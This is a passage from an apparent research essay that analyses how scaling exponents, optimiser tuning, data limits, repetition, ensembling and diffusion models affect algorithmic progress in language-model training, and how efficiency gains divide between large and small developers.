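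Small errors in slope can therefore change the total a great deal. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The abstract on the website of ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, still gives a figure of 6,930x for the same period, about twice the current one. The share due to scale-dependent changes is more robust than the total and stays above half in all these tests.

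The 3,360x figure is within a factor of seven of the 22,000x it was meant to explain, but this agreement is also weak evidence. If Whitfill is right that the fit by Ho and colleagues overstates progress by a large factor, there was less to explain. The difference in slope between the LSTM and the Transformer is better evidence because it does not depend on that fit.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, which is their largest omission. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Six years of better data gave a 12x gain, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7x. Patel and Han warn that their runs were too small to show many of the gains from recipes. They also suspect that data quality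 matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text as well as good text. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that filtering the training text helps at low compute, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Gains from filtering would therefore favour small developers.

### Tuning can tilt a curve

Work on optimisers shows how easily a slope can be mismeasured. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten newer optimisers with AdamW, tuning each one carefully. The best, including Muon, were up to 1.4x as fast as AdamW on models of 100 million parameters but only 1.1x as fast on models of 1.2 billion, so f shrank with scale. Many earlier claims of a 2x speedup had relied on a badly tuned baseline. For a model of 100 million parameters, changing only the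 learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) also think the shrinkage is mostly a tuning problem, in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training, and their best values change as models grow. When Qiu and colleagues adjusted them with rules derived for each optimiser, the gains from Muon and two similar methods stayed close to 1.4x from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the gains quickly disappeared. The researchers also explain that the estimates are fragile because, with a scaling exponent as low as 0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in compute.

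Later results mostly support a constant gain. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) held the overall size of each weight matrix fixed during training. With this change, Muon kept an advantage of 20 to 30% at 1.2 billion parameters, compared with about 10% for the ordinary version. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) varies the length of training instead of model size. Muon saved a roughly constant 1.4x to 1.7x in training tokens across most lengths. Another optimiser, ADANA, started behind Muon but improved faster with more tokens and caught up.

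The same doubt applies to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each family at eleven sizes, trying eight values at each size in shortened runs, and checked that two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer LSTMs. But they took most other settings from a 2017 recipe for small models. If those settings suit larger LSTMs less well, the LSTM's exponent is too low and the Transformer's growing advantage is partly an artefact. They concede that better hyperparameters could narrow the gap or even change the scaling relationship.

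The new experiments may also err in the other direction, understating the Transformer's advantage, because they used sequences of only 128 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that Transformers scale better than LSTMs because they make use of long contexts. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on language with larger models and longer texts, which would be the most useful check.

### How often the exponent changes

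Most earlier work found that a new architecture shifts the curve without changing its slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) as finding little change in exponents across architectures or optimisers. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, call this the conventional wisdom.

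Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of today's language models, so architecture and data affect only the coefficients, which correspond to K in the curve. For example, the part of the loss that comes from limited depth falls in inverse proportion to depth, because the layers of a Transformer act like an ensemble whose errors average out. This would explain why the old and modern Transformers have nearly equal exponents. The LSTM's exponent could still differ, since Liu and Gore allow that other classes of model might have other exponents.

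Their claim that the exponents barely depend on the data is harder to accept. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained Transformers on text from simpler and simpler language models, and the exponents changed steadily as the text got simpler. Gundlach and colleagues note that Hoffmann and colleagues measured a compute exponent of 0.154 for Transformers, against their own 0.093, with a different tokeniser and different text. That difference is more than twice the one between the LSTM and the Transformer. (The models were also far larger.)

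Chen and colleagues report that architecture can change the scaling exponent. Their best design starts as a shallower Transformer. At some point between halfway and four-fifths of the way through training, it becomes deeper by copying its middle layers, and the copies then learn separately. It also normalises the signal between blocks of layers and adds back an earlier representation of the input. Its compute multiplier over a standard Transformer was 1.30 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 1.55 at 10²⁰. A run with 7.4 billion parameters, at eight times the largest compute budget in the fit, did slightly better than the fitted curve predicted. Extending the curves to 10²⁵ FLOP gives a multiplier of 2.7.

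The change in slope is small. A gain that rises from 1.30 to 1.55 over a hundredfold increase in compute corresponds to an exponent about 4% larger, whereas the modern Transformer's exponent is 39% larger than the LSTM's. Chen and colleagues also assumed the same floor for every design, and a slightly lower floor would look much like a slightly steeper slope. The measured slope also depends on tuning. When they reused the standard Transformer's settings for a simpler variant, its improvement in exponent vanished, so earlier studies may have missed small changes in slope.

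Mixture-of-experts designs may be a larger exception. They send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, so a model can have many more parameters for the same compute. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues treats their gain as a constant 2x, based on earlier comparisons. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), which draws on more than 300 trained models, finds that their advantage over dense models (where every parameter works on every token) grows as a power of compute. A model with 17.5 billion parameters had an advantage of more than 7x, as predicted. Forethought points to a second study with a gain of 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP, which also grows with scale. The two estimates are far apart, but if the advantage does grow with scale, nearly all of the progress in the reconstruction depends on scale, and only the 1.3x from later refinements is constant.

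### Progress measured against an old method

When gains depend on scale, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which method one compares with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers with the same design every year. Only the compute grows, by about 4.1x a year, as it has for notable models. Measured against LSTMs, the efficiency of these models improves by about 63% a year. Measured against dense Transformers, it stays at 2x and the rate of progress is zero. (If the mixture-of-experts advantage grows with compute, the second rate is above zero, though nobody has improved the method in that case either.)

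The 63% comes from moving along two lines that spread apart as compute grows. The models get better every year because they use more compute. Someone who fits a yearly trend to historical models, without allowing for different slopes, will count part of that improvement as better algorithms. An estimate that starts from LSTMs can therefore show fast progress without any new ideas, for as long as compute keeps growing.

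This weakens the reply to Ord, which relied on methods improving every year for a developer with a flat budget. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain from algorithms of perhaps 20x. Over the eleven years to 2023, that is 1.3x a year, compared with 2.1x for developers who kept up with the growth in compute. The 20x gain is also less than the 32x they attribute to a decade of hardware improvement.

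Forethought makes a similar comparison with figures from an earlier version of the paper, whose totals were larger. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400x when compute grew as it actually did, doubling about every 7 months. For a developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose only 155x, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of the 155x came from the switch to Transformers, so a developer who had already switched and stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP gained very little more.

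However, past rates of progress at fixed compute are an uncertain guide to future rates. Forethought suggests picturing improvements in pools that open up as compute grows. The pool that opens at 10²⁷ FLOP could be richer or poorer than the ones researchers have already searched. Finding that past progress at fixed compute was slow lowers the forecast for progress if compute stops growing, but it also makes the past less informative about that case.

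### What a steeper slope does to the constant-multiplier premise

The argument that efficiency only changes who benefits assumes that gains multiply compute by a constant factor. The table shows how the gain from replacing LSTMs with 2017-style Transformers instead varies with compute. The values are calculated from the exponents and coefficients that Gundlach and colleagues published. Each multiplier is relative to the Transformer's compute. Only the first row is within the range of their experiments.

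| Training compute | LSTM's excess loss | Transformer's excess loss | Drop in loss | Share of excess removed | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 2.88 | 2.30 | 0.58 | 20% | 29 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2.12 | 1.53 | 0.59 | 28% | 130 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.56 | 1.01 | 0.54 | 35% | 600 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 1.14 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 41% | 2,700 |

With a constant multiplier, the loss fell several times more for the small developer than for the large one. Here the drops are nearly equal, although the developer in the last row starts with a much lower loss. A constant 29x would have lowered that developer's loss by only 0.23. As a share of excess loss, the measure that matches equal steps in benchmark points, the largest developer gains about twice as much as the smallest. The smallest still gains a good deal because it needs 29 times less compute for the same result, a far larger reduction than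 any later refinement has produced at that scale.

Small experiments suggest that most refinements since 2017 give the same gain however much compute is used, but this is probably not true of the most important change of the period. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained more from algorithms than small ones. Sanderson and colleagues put more weight on what small budgets can achieve. They class the Transformer and mixture-of-experts designs as dependent on compute, and newer position encodings, layer normalisation and a faster implementation of attention as independent of it. They gained up to 3.5x in small models by combining independent methods, and conclude that limits on hardware would not stop all progress. The two papers largely agree on which gains depend on compute, but differ on how much the constant gains add up to.

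Scale also affects who can recognise a good method. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, the compute-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew. A developer who could run only the smaller test would have had good reason to drop them. Forethought expects the opposite problem for anyone who hopes to hold back algorithms while compute grows, because at a large enough scale even a clumsy Transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss the difference.

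## What happens when the training data are fixed

The multipliers discussed so far rest on the assumption that a developer with more compute can also find more text to train on. Without new text, the developer can only use extra compute to train a larger model or make more passes over the same text, and both eventually stop helping. The argument that efficiency only changes who benefits relies on this limit, since its second premise is that better algorithms do not change the limit.

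### The data-limited floor

When the text stays fixed at D₀ tokens, the data-limited floor introduced earlier is

E + B/D₀^β

Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For one trillion tokens, D₀^β is 10^(12 × 0.28), or about 2,290. The data penalty (the second term) is therefore 410.7/2,290, or about 0.18, and the data-limited floor is 1.69 + 0.18 = 1.87.

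A model with 10 billion parameters has a loss 0.16 above this floor, and a model with one trillion parameters has a loss 0.03 above it. Since the text is fixed, a tenfold compute multiplier can only be used to increase the number of parameters tenfold. This lowers the smaller model's loss by 0.09 but the larger model's by less than 0.02. On the curve used in the earlier tables, which assumes no limit on text, the same multiplier would lower loss by about 0.05 at the larger model's compute.

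Uncertainty in the constants affects the data penalty most. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 noticeably inflates the penalty. Their refit halves the penalty, and *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), which fits the same formula to 217 of the original runs, gets an even smaller one. The table applies all three sets of constants to one trillion tokens.

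| | 2022 fit | 2024 refit | 2026 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor with unlimited text (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| Data penalty | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Data-limited floor | 1.87 | 1.90 | 1.95 |
| Height above that floor, 10 billion parameters | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Height above that floor, one trillion parameters | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Drop in loss for the trillion-parameter model from ten times the compute | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
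| Drop in the floor from learning twice as much per token | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.012 |

In both fits, more compute does little for a trillion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens once. But their estimates of the data penalty, which is the most that a better way of learning from the same text could remove, differ by a factor of four. Doubling what the model learns from each token would help nearly twice as much as a tenfold increase in compute under the 2022 constants, but less than that increase under the 2026 constants.

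### Reading the same text more than once

The formula assumes that the model reads each token once. Hoffmann and colleagues derive the data penalty from two causes together: the model sees only a sample of all possible text, and a single pass over that sample gives it only a limited number of training steps. A second pass adds steps without adding text, so it should remove part of the penalty. (Chinchilla itself read Wikipedia 3.4 times, though Wikipedia made up only 1% of its data.)

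Muennighoff and colleagues measured how large that part is in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, some for as many as 1,500 epochs, where an epoch is one full pass over the data. They then replaced D in the formula with an effective number of tokens

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R\* is a constant they estimated at about 15. When R is small, D′ is close to the total number of tokens read, so repeated text is almost as good as new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion tokens once. As R grows, the exponential term approaches zero and D′ levels off at U·(1 + R\*), or about 16 times the unique text.

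If this held for the trillion tokens in the example, repetition could make them as useful as up to 16 trillion new tokens. With the 2022 constants, the data penalty would fall from 0.18 to about 0.08. These figures are rough because Muennighoff and colleagues fitted their own constants to different text. But the result still implies that a method that only saves compute is useful after the new text runs out, because the saved compute can be used for more passes over the same text. This benefit ends when further passes no longer improve the model.

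In practice, further passes can make a model worse. If it reads the same text too often, it starts to overfit, which means it memorises details that don't help it predict new text, and its loss on new text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some of their runs, including models trained for 44 epochs, but left it out of their formula because they expected suitable regularisation (any change to training that discourages memorising) to prevent it.

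### Saving compute and learning more from each token

When the training data are fixed, only a more data-efficient method lowers the lowest loss a model can reach, but it may need more compute to do so. Whether it outperforms a method that only saves compute can therefore depend on how much compute the developer has.

Suppose the training data are fixed at one trillion tokens. A compute-saving method needs a tenth of the old method's compute for the same result. A data-efficient method learns as much from one trillion tokens as the old method would from two trillion, but takes three times the compute. With 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, the old method can train a one-billion-parameter model on all the data, and its loss on the 2022 constants is 2.22. The compute-saving method does better, at 2.03, and the data-efficient method does worse, at 2.35. With 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the data-efficient method has the lowest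 loss, at 1.860, compared with 1.876 for the compute-saving method and 1.885 for the old one. However much compute is added, the compute-saving method's loss cannot fall below 1.87, while the data-efficient method's can approach 1.84.

Researchers have found a similar reversal with diffusion language models. A diffusion language model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random in a text, whereas an ordinary language model learns to predict the next token. Each pass hides different tokens, so the model gets a somewhat different exercise from the same text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of model on fixed amounts of text. The ordinary models had lower loss at the compute budget that Hoffmann and colleagues' rule recommends for that text, but the diffusion models had lower loss after many more epochs.

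Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same crossover. It came earlier for larger models and later with more or better text. In their largest test, a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters overtook an ordinary one. Both had a training budget of about 1.5 trillion tokens, or some 150 epochs over 10 billion tokens of Python code.

Researchers disagree about why diffusion models do better here. Ni and colleagues credit several features of the design, such as learning to predict tokens in any order, and report that adding noise to an ordinary model's training helps but doesn't close the gap. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the advantage to randomly hiding tokens, and finds that ordinary models can do as well or better with stronger regularisation. If regularisation explains the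 advantage, developers can get it without switching to diffusion models. According to *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), switching entirely is impractical today because diffusion models need many steps to write good text and the existing software is built around ordinary models.

### Lowering the floor with more compute

The most direct test of whether algorithms can lower the data-limited floor on loss comes from Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They fixed the training data at 200 million tokens of web text and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute. For each method, they increased the compute, fitted a curve to the losses and estimated the floor that the curve approaches. They then compared these floors rather than the losses at a given compute budget.

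The first experiments used the standard recipe of larger models and more epochs. Increasing either one too far caused overfitting. A model with 300 million parameters got worse after too many epochs, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the number of epochs tuned for each. The best loss was 3.75, and a compute multiplier would not help a developer who kept to this recipe improve on it.

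Their first change was to the weight decay, a common form of regularisation that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Most developers set it to 0.1, a value copied from GPT-3. Kim and colleagues tuned it together with the learning rate and the number of epochs, and found that their larger models needed 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. With this change, loss fell steadily as models grew, following

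L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. The floor for a single model is therefore 3.43, well below the 3.75 of the standard recipe. Repeating the experiment with different random seeds moved this estimate by at most 0.02.

The exponent of 1.02 is three times the 0.34 in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, so loss approaches its floor much faster as the model grows. With the higher exponent, growing a model beyond 1.4 billion parameters can lower the loss by less than 0.04, however large the model gets. This is the situation the second premise describes, in which extra compute brings the loss close to a floor that it can't lower.

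Kim and colleagues then lowered the floor again by ensembling. They trained several copies of a model with different random starting values and data orders, and averaged the scores that the copies gave to each possible next token. As more copies of a 300-million-parameter model are added, the loss approaches 3.34. Even three copies, with 900 million parameters in total, beat the floor for a single model of any size. One explanation, which they take from earlier theoretical work, is that text often contains several clues to what comes next. A single model tends to rely on one of them, while independently trained copies pick up different ones.

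The best settings for an ensemble differ from those for a single model. Copies trained for about twice as many epochs with half the weight decay each overfit more, but their errors differ more and cancel out better. With these settings, the floor for the 300-million-parameter ensembles fell to 3.27. Kim and colleagues estimated that the floor would be 3.17 if both the number of copies and the size of each copy grew without limit.

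They also converted these floors into data efficiency by working out how much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. It would need 2.29 times as much text to match the regularised single model and 5.17 times as much to match the combined recipe. Both figures depend on extrapolating to infinite size, but the models they trained come fairly close. The standard recipe would need 2.09 times the text to match their best single model and 3.75 times to match an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. A good part of the gain comes from fixing the standard recipe, which overfitted badly. Compared with a well-regularised single model, the combined recipe improves data efficiency by a factor of 2.3.

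By the rule C ≈ 6ND, training the ensemble of five large models that produced these gains took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, if each model made 16 passes over the text. That is roughly ten thousand times the 10¹⁶ FLOP that Hoffmann and colleagues' rule gives for 200 million tokens. With unlimited text, a developer could use the same compute to train one model with about a billion parameters on 21 billion new tokens, which would almost certainly be better. Ensembling on this scale makes sense only when no more text is available.

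The resulting model need not take much compute to run. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a single model of that size on a mixture of this text and the original data. This student model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of its size trained in the normal way. It kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage with an eighth of the parameters. Its loss was also below 3.43, the floor for single models of any size trained on the original data alone.

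The improvements in loss carried over to tests of ability. Kim and colleagues took an existing model with 3 billion parameters and trained it further on mathematical text. With the usual settings, 4 billion tokens gave an average score of 30.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, and 73 billion tokens gave 39.2%. With the same 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and repeated passes over the data raised the score to 35.8%, and an ensemble of eight models raised it to 40.6%.

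Kim and colleagues repeated the main experiment with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. When they fitted each recipe's floors against the amount of text, the exponents were nearly equal (0.23 to 0.24), and so were the losses that the recipes approached with unlimited text (1.89 to 1.96). This pattern corresponds to a constant multiplier of data, just as a sideways shift corresponds to a constant multiplier of compute. Such a multiplier lowers the floor for any fixed amount of text but does not change the unpredictability of the text itself. If the factor of 5.17 held at a trillion tokens, it would lower the data-limited floor by 0.07 using the 2022 constants or 0.04 using the 2024 refit. That is two to four times what the trillion-parameter model in the example would gain from ten times the compute. However, a trillion tokens is more than 600 times the largest dataset in the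 experiments.

### Later work on scarce data

Two later papers confirm that the standard recipe was a weak baseline and lower the loss further. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with diffusion models on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, a diffusion model with 257 million parameters reached a loss of 3.60 and an ordinary one 3.88. With much stronger weight decay, the ordinary model reached 3.42 and the diffusion model 3.48. The published figure for a diffusion model is an upper bound on its true loss, so the two models may be equally good. Most of diffusion's advantage therefore came from comparing it with poorly regularised ordinary models.

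Xu and colleagues then applied the useful part of diffusion, random masking, to an ordinary model. Their method trains the model on each text twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden, and the model predicts the next token both times. This lowered the loss at every size they tried, by 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters and about 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion. They estimate that the method helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. But it needs two forward passes for each batch instead of one, so a developer with plenty of text would be better off without it.

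Their results also count against the formula behind the worked example. Because the formula simply adds the two penalties, extra text should lower the loss by the same amount for a small model and a large one. In their experiments, extra text helped large models more. They propose a formula in which the penalties interact:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

Here ρ sets how sharply the loss switches from being limited by model size to being limited by data. When they fitted both formulas to runs with up to 300 million tokens and predicted the results for 400 million, the typical error was 0.006 for the new formula and 0.031 for the old one. Under both formulas, the loss levels off at a data-limited floor when N grows and U is fixed. But the new formula puts the loss with unlimited data and parameters at 0.31, against 1.89 to 1.96 in the fits by Kim and colleagues. We evidently can't determine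 how low the loss could go from experiments on a few hundred million tokens.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) looked at how a developer should use a given compute budget when text is scarce. It examined a recipe that Lovelace and colleagues published earlier in 2026, which uses a formula with an overfitting penalty that grows with model size and the number of epochs. For 100 million tokens, the formula predicts that loss is lowest at 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and that using more compute than this makes the model worse.

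Baron and colleagues attributed this to the recipe, which kept the weight decay fixed at every scale and did not consider ensembles. They searched for the best settings in 110 combinations of model size, data and epochs, and fitted a rule to the results. The best weight decay scales roughly as N^0.40·R^0.66·U^(−0.87), where R here counts all the epochs, so larger models and more repetition need more regularisation, and more text needs less. They also added a term for the benefit of ensembling, which grows with the number of copies M roughly as 1 − 1/M.

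The older recipe reached its best loss of 3.35 at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The new one reached 3.27 with the same compute and less than 3.20 with ten times as much. With the new weight decay rule but no ensembles, the loss eventually rose again, so both changes were necessary. As the budget grows, the new recipe keeps the model size and the number of epochs nearly constant and spends the extra compute on more copies. The benefit of adding copies is also limited, because it grows as 1 − 1/M for M copies, which is already 0.88 with eight. Extra compute therefore keeps reducing the loss for longer than under the older recipe, before it levels off at a lower value.

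The main open question is whether such gains persist at much larger scales. Kim and colleagues' fits predict a constant gain in data efficiency. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) studied two other methods, repeating and paraphrasing a fixed body of text, in models with 14 to 600 million parameters. It found that extra compute becomes a poorer substitute for new text as the model grows and as more text is available. The study did not test ensembles, but its findings are a reason not to assume that a fivefold gain at 200 million tokens would persist at trillions.

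### Is the supply of data really fixed?

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the compute spent on pretraining grows fourfold, so the supply of text is nearly fixed by comparison. If developers increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion, four times the compute requires twice the text, and demand for text doubles each year. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and repeated passes. Epoch AI's summary of the paper gives a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they trained small models on very large amounts of text.

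But the number of tokens is a poor measure of what a model can learn from them. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, which he says performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 despite having almost the same architecture and training setup. He attributes the difference to a larger dataset that is much closer to the tasks used to test models, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, and he suspects that it can recall more from obscure old forum posts than Qwen3 can.

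Millidge acknowledges that his case rests on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence. He proposed testing it by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han ran this kind of experiment in *pretraining progress is mostly data* and, as described earlier, found that data contributed more than model recipes. The two kinds of gain were largely independent, since adding one effect for the recipe and one for the data explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores.

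One result from that experiment supports Millidge's point about matching data to tests. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, scored lower than models trained on OpenWebText, a 2019 collection. Patel and Han suggest that much of the material in the Pile does little to improve scores on the English multiple-choice questions they used. Better data can therefore raise the score a model reaches with a fixed number of tokens, which lowers the floor for that ability, though the gain may not carry over to other abilities.

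Filtering is also worth more to developers who are short of compute than to those who are short of text. Suppose a filter keeps a share s of the text, and each token it keeps is worth q average tokens. A developer without enough compute to train on all the original text gets the full benefit of q. A developer who has already trained on all of it has only s times as many tokens left, so the filtered text is worth q·s times the original. If a filter keeps a tenth of the text and each remaining token is worth five, the first pass over the data becomes five times as valuable for the developer short of compute and half as valuable for the one short of text. Repeating the filtered text can make up some of the difference, but Patel and Han say that heavy filtering forces developers into dozens of epochs, which gives worse results than a larger dataset of lower average quality. They also note that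 most of the collections they tested are selections from the same web crawl, so this kind of progress depends on a finite supply of text.

Developers can also add to the stock of data. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in Python code doubled the effective number of tokens, even for tests in ordinary language. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) mixes web text with versions rewritten by a language model. Using 32 rewrites of each document was equivalent to having 1.48 times as much original text. Joining a document's rewrites into one long document, or lengthening the document with inserted explanations, raised this to as much as 1.80 times. The advantage over separate rewrites kept growing as the number of rewrites increased. If the rewriting model was trained on other text, some of this gain comes from that extra data.

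Companies also buy new data. Millidge estimates that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each have yearly revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI companies as far as he can tell. This money pays for experts to write questions and worked answers, and for simulated websites and software in which models can practise through reinforcement learning. So "fixed data" describes public web text fairly well, but not everything a leading developer trains on.

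### Premise 2 and the largest developers

The second premise is true of methods that only save compute, such as a faster way to run the same calculation, but not of stronger weight decay, ensembling or training on partly hidden text, because each of these lowers the floor for the same data. These are also algorithmic improvements, although several use more compute and would count as less efficient by the usual measures.

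The two kinds of improvement can also reinforce each other. The lower floors in Kim and colleagues' experiments took thousands of times more compute than a normal run on the same text. A method that reduces the compute needed for training makes such recipes more practical, so it can help a developer reach a lower loss on fixed data without changing any floor. Even a constant compute multiplier may therefore help a leading developer more than the worked example suggests.

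How soon this matters depends on how close the largest developers are to a data limit, and there is little direct evidence about that. The size of their models makes a large difference. At the 20 tokens per parameter that Chinchilla used, a developer would not need the whole stock of 300 trillion tokens until a run of about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But developers who want models that are cheap to run often train smaller ones on more data. Kim and colleagues put current practice at up to 2,000 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model with 150 billion parameters would use the whole stock in a run of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

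Such a model would have used all the available text, but its loss would not be close to the lowest that text allows. Under the 2024 refit, its data penalty would be only 0.01 and its parameter penalty 0.06, because it is small for the amount of text it was trained on. Its developer could lower the loss by about 0.03 by using ten times the compute to train a larger model on the same text, but that model would be more expensive to run. These estimates are rough because the formula's constants come from far smaller training runs.

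The ensembling results also suggest that developers won't need extreme measures for some time. By Baron and colleagues' rule of thumb, training a second copy of a model becomes worthwhile at a compute budget of about 1.4 × 10⁴ × U^1.9 FLOP, where U is the number of tokens in the dataset. For 100 million tokens, this is about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For a trillion tokens, 2,500 times their largest dataset, it would be about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer with more text would need a still larger budget before an ensemble beat a single model.

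## Who gains when training becomes more efficient

A data limit affects how much the largest developers can still improve. Who gains from a better method also depends on how developers use the savings, who knows the method, and whether people can use models that someone else trained.

### Two effects of the same shift

*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether AI companies with large datasets would face more competition if systems could learn from less data. It concludes that people are only partly right to expect efficiency to favour newcomers by lowering the cost of entry.

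Let f(d) be the performance a developer gets from an amount of data d, and assume that more data always helps. A more data-efficient method works as if the developer had a larger amount, g(d), so performance becomes f(g(d)). This has two consequences:

- Since g(d) is larger than d, f(g(d)) is higher than f(d). Every developer gets better performance from the data it already has, which is the performance effect.
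- There is also some smaller amount d′ for which g(d′) equals d. A developer with only d′ can now reach the performance that used to require d, which is the access effect.

Both effects follow from g(d) being larger than d. On a graph, they are the vertical and horizontal distances between the same two curves. Wherever the curve is still rising, a method that shifts it therefore also widens access, and vice versa.

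The form of g determines how the gains compare between developers. Tucker and colleagues describe one case in which efficiency multiplies everyone's data by a constant, and another in which it adds the same amount to everyone's. Suppose one company has 1,000 examples and another has a million. Doubling both still leaves the second with a thousand times as much data as the first. Adding 10,000 to both gives the first company eleven times its original data and the second only 1% more. The additive case fits the idea that efficiency mainly helps small developers much better. Tucker and colleagues suggest it as a model of transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned from one dataset to do better on another task.

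Pilz and colleagues also described the same two effects in terms of spending on compute. Better chips and algorithms together cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet from over $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021, which is an access effect.

### Three developers and one capability

Pilz and colleagues consider three hypothetical developers. One spends heavily to lead the field, one has a moderate budget, and the third is an individual or small research group. At first, none of them can train a model with a given capability, X. As efficiency improves, the largest developer reaches X first, then the middle one, and finally the smallest. By then, the largest developer has moved well beyond X.

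The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone has equal access to improvements in efficiency, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues discuss what happens when each assumption fails, but they give no figures for the example.

The table below uses invented budgets of 10²⁶, 10²⁴ and 10²² FLOP. Capability X initially takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and better algorithms cut this by a factor of 3 each year. Where budgets grow, they quadruple each year. Ord uses both rates.

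| Years until each developer has Capability X | Largest | Middle | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | 1.0 | 5.2 | 9.4 |
| Only the largest developer's budget grows | 0.4 | 5.2 | 9.4 |
| The two larger developers' budgets grow | 0.4 | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| The other two learn each method a year late | 1.0 | 6.2 | 10.4 |
| A developer releases a model with X four months after the largest developer reaches it | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

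In the first row, the middle developer reaches X about four years after the leader. By then, the leader can train with a hundred times the compute that X requires, so the gap between their budgets is the same as at the start.

*Rising budgets* mostly help the leader, because the companies that spend the most have also increased their spending fastest. Pilz and colleagues report that GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020 and that GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. In the second row, the leader reaches X sooner and the middle developer gains nothing. By the time the middle developer reaches X, the leader's budget is more than 100,000 times as large, so the growth could not last that long. If the middle developer's budget grows equally fast, the middle developer reaches X less than two years after the leader, although the leader still has a hundred times as much compute.

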